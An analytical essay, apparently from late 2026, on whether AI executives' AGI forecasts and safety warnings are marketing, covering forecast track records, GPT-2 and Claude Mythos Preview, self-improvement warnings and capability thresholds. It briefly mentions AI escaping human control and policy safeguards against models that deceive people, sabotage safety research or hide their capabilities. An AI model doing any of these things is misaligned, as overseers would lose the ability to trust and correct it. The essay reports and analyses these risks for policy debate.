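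At about the same time, Altman told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that he didn't think "we are anywhere close". Altman then said he had "meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Altman needed investors. Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI, but it also still had a contract with OpenAI whose terms depended on whether AGI had arrived.

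Altman soon made literal claims about AGI again. In the July podcast, 龙 reports, he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model at the time, was near the threshold, though he admitted that he might be too confident about the models OpenAI was about to release. In August he told Time magazine that he expected OpenAI to declare by December that it had achieved AGI internally, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026).

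On Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, TechSpot reports. He thought it mattered more that AI had become productive and profitable, and that more chips would make it more so. "Now, compute is revenue," he said in the results announcement. Nvidia had just reported $96.2 billion in sales for the quarter. On the call, Huang said his only regret about investing in the AI labs was not investing "more and sooner", and that two of them would probably go public soon.

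A few days later, Altman told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and then called it an "irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). On 3 September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the term to launch GPT-6 Astra. He conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and suggested that people might one day see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler. OpenAI needed attention for the launch because Meta had released its own new model the day before, and Hermes reports that Meta's model scored higher on an independent index than the models OpenAI was then selling.

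*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang posted those words on 6 September. He noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more would soon come online. The same day, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives said they were 80 per cent of the way to AGI and expected to have it internally by the end of the year. People who worked at OpenAI or supplied it therefore disagreed about whether AGI had arrived and whether the term meant anything.

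A sales motive is easy to find for each of Huang's statements, which weakens the explanation. Announcing AGI implies that Nvidia's chips have produced something historic. Calling AGI a senseless goal implies that customers should keep buying chips even after someone reaches it. If Huang's interests can explain both statements, we can't infer much about whether he believes either one from the fact that it suits him.

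Evidence that such statements raise a company's value is mostly indirect. Nvidia's shares had slipped after the August results, but rose by more than 5 per cent while executives were speaking on the call, according to Fortune (2026). The company had also just forecast sales growth of 70 per cent for its next financial year, compared with the 44 per cent analysts expected, and that alone could explain the rise. A cleaner test is a 2001 study by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau of companies that had changed their names to internet-style "dotcom" names. The companies' shares gained about 74 per cent, relative to what would otherwise have been expected, in the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much business they did online. A fashionable label can therefore move share prices. But those were mostly small companies, and the study doesn't show what the word "AGI"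 adds to the value of a lab whose large investors can ask to see its test results.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Only forecasts with a stated or clearly implied date can show whether executives tend to predict too early. Some of these forecasts are now due. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quotes one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of an August 2026 interview, Altman gives his own verdict on another.

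| Speaker | Forecast | Due | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015 | Self-driving is "almost" a solved problem | Within a few years | Much too early | Thais |
| Jensen Huang, 2017 | Self-driving cars are possible "right now" | 2017 | Much too early | Thais |
| Sam Altman, 2023 | GPT-4 will quickly upend the software industry | Within a few years | Too early, as Altman admits | Huxiu |
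| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human | Around the end of 2025 | Missed, unless a few skills are enough | AI Now Institute |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents came, but adoption lagged | Futurism |
| Dario Amodei, by March 2025 | AGI "could come as early as 2026" | No firm date | Can't be scored, because "could" allows for any outcome | Barfield |
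| OpenAI, late 2025 | An AI research assistant at the level of an intern | September 2026 | Met, in OpenAI's own judgement | Latent Space |

This sample can't give a fair success rate, because journalists quote bold forecasts more often than dull ones and critics collect the ones that turned out wrong. Most of the failed forecasts were about how soon AI would change the world outside the lab.

Altman now explains his own error the same way. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected the software industry to be transformed quickly. Three years later he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. Companies change their purchasing and procedures slowly, whatever the models can do. Altman gave himself as an example, saying he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but still opens his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list as he has for twenty years.

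A forecast by Amodei went wrong in a similar way. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. This did not come true across the software industry as a whole, though Amodei later said that it had at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. An executive who spends every day among the earliest adopters could easily mistake their habits for everyone's.

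OpenAI's research assistant is the clearest success in the table, but OpenAI set the target and judged its own success. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said in August that the still unreleased Astra was the "intern" he had aimed for. Interns' abilities vary, and no outside examiner had agreed on what Astra should be able to do. The same problem will arise if OpenAI announces this month that it has achieved AGI internally. Other forecasts are for later dates. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reports that Altman has set a target of March 2028 for a fully autonomous AI researcher, and has suggested that by the end of that year more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. In March 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected human-level AI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

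All of this is evidence of error, which is different from saying more than one believes. Comparing a company's actions with its executives' statements can help show whether they believe what they say. In January 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. According to 龙, the company was meanwhile branching out into consumer apps and media, partly so that it would have some use for its chips if revenue grew more slowly than planned. OpenAI therefore seems to have been less confident than Altman sounded in public. This isn't proof, because someone can be sure that a technology will work and still doubt that customers will pay for it in time. OpenAI's private planning turned out to be too cautious about revenue, which Altman said grew faster than anyone in the industry had expected, and he said the hedge now sounds absurd to him.

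### Were the outsiders any better?

Researchers outside the companies have made large errors in the other direction. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed thousands of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would become able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around the middle of the century, which was more than twenty years too late. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Both proofs have been checked by computer.

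Altman's forecasts for this kind of work look much better. Fortune (2025) reports that he told the German newspaper Die Welt in 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, no models could do things that people cannot. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way, so it is debatable whether the AI did what people could not, but the forecast has come true, or very nearly, more than three years early.

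The same survey's median estimate for when machines will outdo people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2060 estimate from the equivalent survey a year before. A median that can move that far in one year, even among thousands of researchers with no common financial interest, is a poor standard for judging how much an executive has exaggerated.

Critics often cite another survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The AI Now Institute reports that 76 per cent of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This contradicts what many executives were saying in early 2025, but the passing of time cannot prove it wrong, because if a lab reaches AGI, defenders of the researchers' view can say that the lab did more than scale up current approaches. The same is true of Yann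 LeCun's statement to AFP that year that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and has since founded a company to pursue a different approach, so he now has a commercial interest too.

Sceptics have also been slow to recognise progress in self-driving cars, the standard example of failed AI hype. Musk and Huang predicted these cars years too early. But when Thais wrote in 2024 that safe and reliable autonomous vehicles "remain beyond the immediate horizon", Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

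In forecasts whose dates have now passed, executives mostly expected AI to spread through the economy sooner than it did, while outside researchers mostly expected it to succeed at very hard intellectual work later than it did. An investor who wants to know when AI will replace a company's staff should therefore discount what executives say. Their claims about what the next model will be able to do may deserve more trust, at least when they describe something an outsider can check.

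### The view that AGI is a sales pitch

Some critics object to the concept of AGI as well as to the dates executives attach to it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a "vague signifier" that lets technology executives collect billions in investment and public money while avoiding accountability. In their view, definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it. The AI Now Institute argues that forecasts of imminent AGI are "central to their sales pitch for investment", and that by keeping money flowing into ever larger models, these forecasts protect the few companies that already control the necessary data and computing power. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off".

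This criticism works best against claims that have neither a date nor a test. At the American president's announcement of Stargate, a huge data-centre project, in January 2025, Masayoshi Son said that AGI was "coming very, very soon". The claim was too vague to be proved wrong, and Son had a strong reason to make it because he runs SoftBank, one of the project's main investors.

The critics overreach in places too. The AI Now Institute says that companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", and cites Altman's January 2025 post and a Microsoft paper about GPT-4, but neither gives any such date. Hanna and Bender also say that AGI doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology. They may be right that the term is too vague to refer to anything, but the financial motive they describe can't show that the technology is far away. Thais defines hype as any claim about AI's performance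 or capabilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support, a definition that also covers a confident statement that language models will never reach AGI.

One reply to the critics is that investors who put billions into a lab can judge its claims for themselves. They can demand to see its accounts and test results, and they hear its rivals' objections. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Musk and Altman were accusing each other of scamming investors. But Stein's model shows that the incentive to exaggerate remains even when investors discount claims by exactly the right amount. The money is also increasingly coming from people with less access to the labs. Someone whose pension fund buys into the $500 billion platform that Nvidia is helping to set up will know the labs' technology mainly from what executives say in public.

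OpenAI also risked a public failure by naming September 2026 for its research assistant, which is some evidence that it believed the forecast. A purely cynical executive would keep saying that AGI was ten years away. But the risk may be small, because an executive who can redefine the target after the deadline has passed risks little by setting one. Thais notes that Musk has repeatedly had to retract or qualify his claims about self-driving, and he has had no trouble raising money since. Altman took back his claim to have basically built AGI by calling it spiritual. A near date is worth the most to a company that needs the money now.

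A better reply is that executives who all sell AI disagree with one another. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* cited several who were backing away from the term AGI. Marc Benioff of the business software company Salesforce called AGI marketing "hypnosis". Amodei said he had "always disliked" the term, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, called it "outdated". Nadella dismissed companies' declarations that they had reached AGI as "benchmark hacking". The article suggested that the industry was giving up on the term because language models could not reach the goal. Within months, Huang and Brockman announced that AGI had been reached.

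Each company's particular commercial interests can explain some of these differences. Salesforce doesn't need to raise money for a frontier model, and it would suffer if customers came to think that one could replace its software. Google can pay for DeepMind's research out of its advertising profits, and Hassabis has given later dates than Amodei or Musk, whose AI companies depended on outside investors. But Altman and Brockman work for the same company and need the same investors, so their interest in raising money can't explain why they said opposite things about AGI within days of each other.

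## Whether warnings of danger are advertising

AI executives and researchers sometimes warn that the technology they are building could help hackers, escape human control or even kill everyone. Critics suspect that these warnings are advertising. A machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful, so the warning makes the product sound impressive, and speaking up makes the company look responsible. The warning may also help the company if lawmakers who worry about extinction neglect the harm AI does today, or pass safety rules that a large company can afford to follow but a small rival can't.

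### Where the charge comes from

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), quotes Vinsel's definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel mainly meant outside critics who believe a company's boasts and turn them into fears, but others have since applied the term to warnings from inside the industry. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* uses it for the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says of OpenAI's approach that "the paranoia is the marketing".

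*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that companies hoping to become the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. A customer who hears that AI could wipe out civilisation will assume it can do routine office work. Warnings may also be more believable than boasts, because people may not think to discount them in the same way. One reason Dario Amodei gave in 2024 for Anthropic having said so little about AI's benefits was that AI companies that dwell on them "can come off like propagandists" (quoted in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, 2026).

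The charge that warnings serve AI companies' political interests comes in two versions. *AGI Hype*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the companies gain when lawmakers concentrate on AGI. If AGI arrives, nobody can say who will benefit. If it doesn't, the companies will be free to profit from the ordinary AI they sell, because lawmakers will have written rules for AGI instead of rules that would have restrained them. A commenter replied that lawmakers who choose policies for a world without AGI, merely because AGI hype suits Sam Altman, will have made a serious mistake if AGI comes. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made a nearly opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. A company could hope for either outcome, but the two versions can't both be true of the same law, because Sacks's requires rules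 that hurt somebody in the industry and the forum essay's requires rules that hardly matter.

Critics also disagree about motive. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and Seymour doesn't doubt that the researchers who issue them are sincere. This weaker version of the charge involves no accusation of lying, so proof of sincerity can't refute it. But the charge also gives listeners no reason to think that a warning is false. To judge that, they need to know what the speaker lost by giving it, whether anyone could check it, and whether it came true.

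### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and released a version less than a tenth of that size. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. The company published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

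Withholding the large version of GPT-2 cost OpenAI very little money because the company had no product to sell. But OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers, many of whom accused it of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its results. Outsiders could test the small model at once, but they couldn't test whether the large one was dangerous until August. That month, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of it, which they had made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

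GPT-2 did no notable harm. OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse to expect, but several years too early. In 2024 it reported shutting down five covert influence campaigns that used its much stronger later models, though it didn't think the models had much increased their audience. In 2019 the company had also said it wasn't sure its decision was right and called the staged release an experiment. OpenAI wouldn't have needed to admit this if it were only boasting, but few of the headlines mentioned it.

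### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available, because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to the developer Simon Willison. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

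Much of Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos would have worked as advertising. Even the safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), began with a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he had a motive to play the model down. His $100 million may have referred to the credits, which Anthropic was giving away.

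The warning cost Anthropic whatever it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone for nine weeks. But the credits cost it only what it spent on running the model, and they introduced some of the world's largest software companies to the product. Anthropic set the price for participants at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. On 9 June it put Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on general sale for $10 and $50. That was still twice the price of its next best model, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The release was consistent with the April warning, in which Anthropic had said it hoped to offer such models widely once it could do so safely.

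Ding's model of safety warnings helps to show what can be inferred from such a cost. A laboratory's benefit from publishing a warning is

b = Lσ + s,

where L is what an accident would cost the laboratory, σ is how much the warning lowers the chance of that accident, and s is any outside reward for speaking. Suppose that an accident would cost a laboratory $10 billion and that a warning would make it one percentage point less likely. Lσ is then $100 million. If the warning costs $150 million in lost sales and help to rivals, a laboratory with no outside reward will stay silent. If it speaks anyway, it must think the protection is worth more than that. But if publicity is worth another $80 million, it will speak even though it values the protection at only $100 million. The marketing value of a warning therefore makes the company's sacrifice less informative. It doesn't make the danger less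 real, because in Ding's model the laboratory can warn only if it has evidence that others can verify.

Outsiders could verify much of what was said about Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and published its results within days. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up over earlier ones in a field that was already improving quickly. The model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, and could carry out a long simulated attack from start to finish. The testers gave it access to vulnerable networks and told it to attack, so the result doesn't show how it would do against a well-defended company.

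In the institute's tests a month later, a newer version of the model completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second one, which no model had managed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. So Anthropic was right about the danger, but its main rival was not far behind.

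By June, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that defenders could no longer patch flaws as fast as AI found them. If so, the head start Anthropic gave defenders had protected them less than one would expect from the number of flaws found.

This warning was true, and it was also very good advertising, because Anthropic sells a tool for finding flaws in software. Willison (2026), who thought the British tests supported Anthropic's claims, reported Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more money the testers spent on running it. Anyone who wants secure software must therefore spend more on looking for flaws than attackers do.

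### The warning about self-improvement

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They warned that AI might soon be able to design and train its own successors without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that this could make it easier for humans to lose control of AI. They also reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

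Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public the week before, at a valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers wondered whether the company was stirring up excitement for the sale. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a frontier developer is nearly always raising money or about to launch something, so almost any warning will come shortly before an event it might help. OpenAI had also published concerns about self-improvement in December 2025, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (Axios, 2026).

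A better reason for suspicion is that the warning committed Anthropic to almost nothing. The company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it, but no system for verifying that existed. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would only change which company was in front. That may well be right, but a company that makes this argument can warn of disaster and keep working at full speed.

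Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take humans at least 16 hours. The figures for Anthropic's own code come from Anthropic alone. Favaro and Clark were fairly careful with them. They wrote that the eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. They also put Claude's share of the code below the 90 per cent or more that Anthropic's leaders had claimed in public. But Nolan's news story repeated the eightfold figure without the caveat.

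Favaro and Clark also report a test in which Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark add that on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. A reader who skips the footnote will think that Claude's research judgement is closer to a human's than it is.

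The central warning, that self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", has no date, so it can't be scored. Favaro and Clark also wrote that, if the trend held, AI could by the end of 2026 be completing tasks that take a skilled person days. By December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more, so this forecast has held up well.

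### A resignation and its aftermath

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people developing AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

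Coxon had less to gain from hype than an executive does. He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he was attacking OpenAI too. A sceptic could say that he gained fame from the post, which over 100 million people saw, but he couldn't have counted on a huge audience, because earlier warnings of this kind had drawn much less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February reached about 1 million views.

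Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says, but not that he is right. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the prediction of extinction but accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies think. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) complains that Coxon offered little hard evidence of what he had seen inside. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure.

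Anthropic staff soon confirmed his account of their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

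Hubinger's remarks fit the first part of the marketing theory, since they make the technology sound powerful. They fit the second part badly, because a company that wants to look responsible doesn't benefit when its own head of alignment science says it has no plan. The belief that AI could be catastrophic also isn't confined to people with something to sell. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The estimates are almost impossible to check, since nobody would be left to check them after an extinction, and survival to 2036 would still be consistent with Hubinger's 10 per cent.

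Seymour says people keep building something they think might kill everyone because "the risk is the justification". They reason that if careful people don't build it, careless ones will. Marks lists fear of less responsible competitors among the companies' reasons, along with commercial pressure. On this view, belief in the danger sustains the business even if it impresses no customers, because it gives worried people a reason to work at these companies.

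It is unclear whether investors like to hear about extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirised the problem with mock risk factors for an AI company's share sale, starting with the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's value kept rising through a year of warnings, but its products were also improving, so the rise doesn't show that the warnings helped. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements by the world's 100 largest companies, found that 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risks and almost none acknowledged dangerous capabilities. Few of those companies sell frontier models, so most have less to gain from making AI sound powerful. A reputation for danger can also prompt intervention by the government, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

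### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls existential risks "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff have argued that talk of a takeover by superintelligent AI distracts the public and regulators from the power that a few companies already have.

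*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter. If the critics are right, people who saw the headlines about the threat to humanity should rate present harms lower than the control group does.

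| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
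| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value below 0.05 conventionally means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, and the adjustment allows for the number of tests. The only result in the direction the critics expect came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. That result just missed the threshold and disappeared in the larger third experiment. Extinction headlines had only one clear effect, which was in the opposite direction: they made people think AI more capable of causing present harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

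Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern about AI, while campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. Critics can use this to make a different argument, that warnings of extinction attract attention but move few people to act.

Neither study included lawmakers, who have limited time for hearings and might be easier to distract. Hoes and Gilardi also measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines in 2024, not after months of news coverage. But the public was paying attention to present harms when Coxon's post spread in September 2026. Lichtenberg cites a poll in which 77 per cent of Americans worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved over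 the summer to pause or restrict new ones. Lichtenberg thinks this anger is part of the reason so many people listened to Coxon, which would mean that a present harm drew attention to a distant one.

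## How rules tied to capability reward understatement

A company can warn that AI in general is dangerous without having to do anything about it. But it may have to delay, restrict or withhold one of its own models if it finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability or computing power at which a law or the company's own policy requires more safeguards. The company usually makes that finding itself, so it can gain by not making it.

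Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs a developer $200 million in safeguards and lost sales. If the model really has crossed the threshold and the developer releases it without the safeguards, there is a one in ten chance of an accident that costs the developer $5 billion, an expected loss of $500 million. Let p be the probability, in the developer's own judgement, that the model has crossed the threshold. Declaring pays only when

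$500 million × p > $200 million,

which means when p is above 40 per cent. But the accident would also cost other people $45 billion. With their losses included, the expected loss is $5 billion, and the safeguards are worth their price whenever p is above 4 per cent. Between 4 and 40 per cent, the developer gains by concluding that the model falls short, and everyone else loses more than it gains. Test results in that range are ambiguous, so people at the company can reach the convenient conclusion without lying to anyone.

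The developer may even prefer not to test whether its model has crossed the threshold. If the chance of an accident were one in a hundred, the developer would expect to lose only $50 million by releasing a model that had crossed it. But if a test showed that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid that loss.

### Who decides

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while the companies' own policies base theirs on what a model can do.

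| Rule | Threshold | Who decides whether a model has crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The developer counts, and the European Commission can overrule it |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The developer counts, and the state can take it to court |
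| Anthropic's policy | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to speed up AI research | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's policy | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's policy | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Google |

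Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is harmless and should be exempt, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model trained with less computing power. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

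Outsiders have less say over the companies' policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject the safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's 2024 policy left the final decision to the chief executive and one other officer, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Since April 2026, a trust that appoints members of Anthropic's board has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and veto the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of that company's policy, calls the policy's new governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

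California's SB 53 gives these policies legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety policy and keep to it, and it prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so, but it doesn't limit how capable a model can be. A company that writes a demanding policy therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague policy. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its policy under the law. It says its Preparedness Framework also covers its own practices, including some that go beyond what the law requires. A court might find promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework harder to enforce.

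### Staying just under a number

French labour law shows how firms respond to a numerical threshold. A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow costlier procedures for large layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen examined French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but they found an excess of firms just below 50 employees and a sudden drop at 50, a pattern economists call bunching. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, so even a modest burden can cause visible bunching. Bunching alone doesn't show whether firms really stayed small or only reported that they had.

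Nobody has shown a comparable cluster of AI models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and such a cluster would be hard to detect. France has many firms, but only a few dozen developers train models near these thresholds, and most no longer publish how much computing power they use. An outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't distinguish a model at 0.9 × 10²⁵ from one at 1.1 × 10²⁵. A developer might also end up just under a threshold because improving its data gave better results than buying more computing time.

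The largest developers have little reason to bunch just below the thresholds. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above the European threshold, and a company that kept its training below that level today would find it very hard to compete. Complying also costs little compared with a frontier training run. Bunching is more likely at California's revenue threshold and among smaller companies, for which paperwork is a larger share of the cost. A developer close to a computing threshold also has some choice about what to count, such as the computing power it used to generate training data. But an auditor can check bills for chips and electricity, which is an advantage over a threshold that depends on judging what a model can do.

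### Reading a threshold narrowly

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a company's own policy. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" level of risk in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI's policy called for safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

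OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the policy's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

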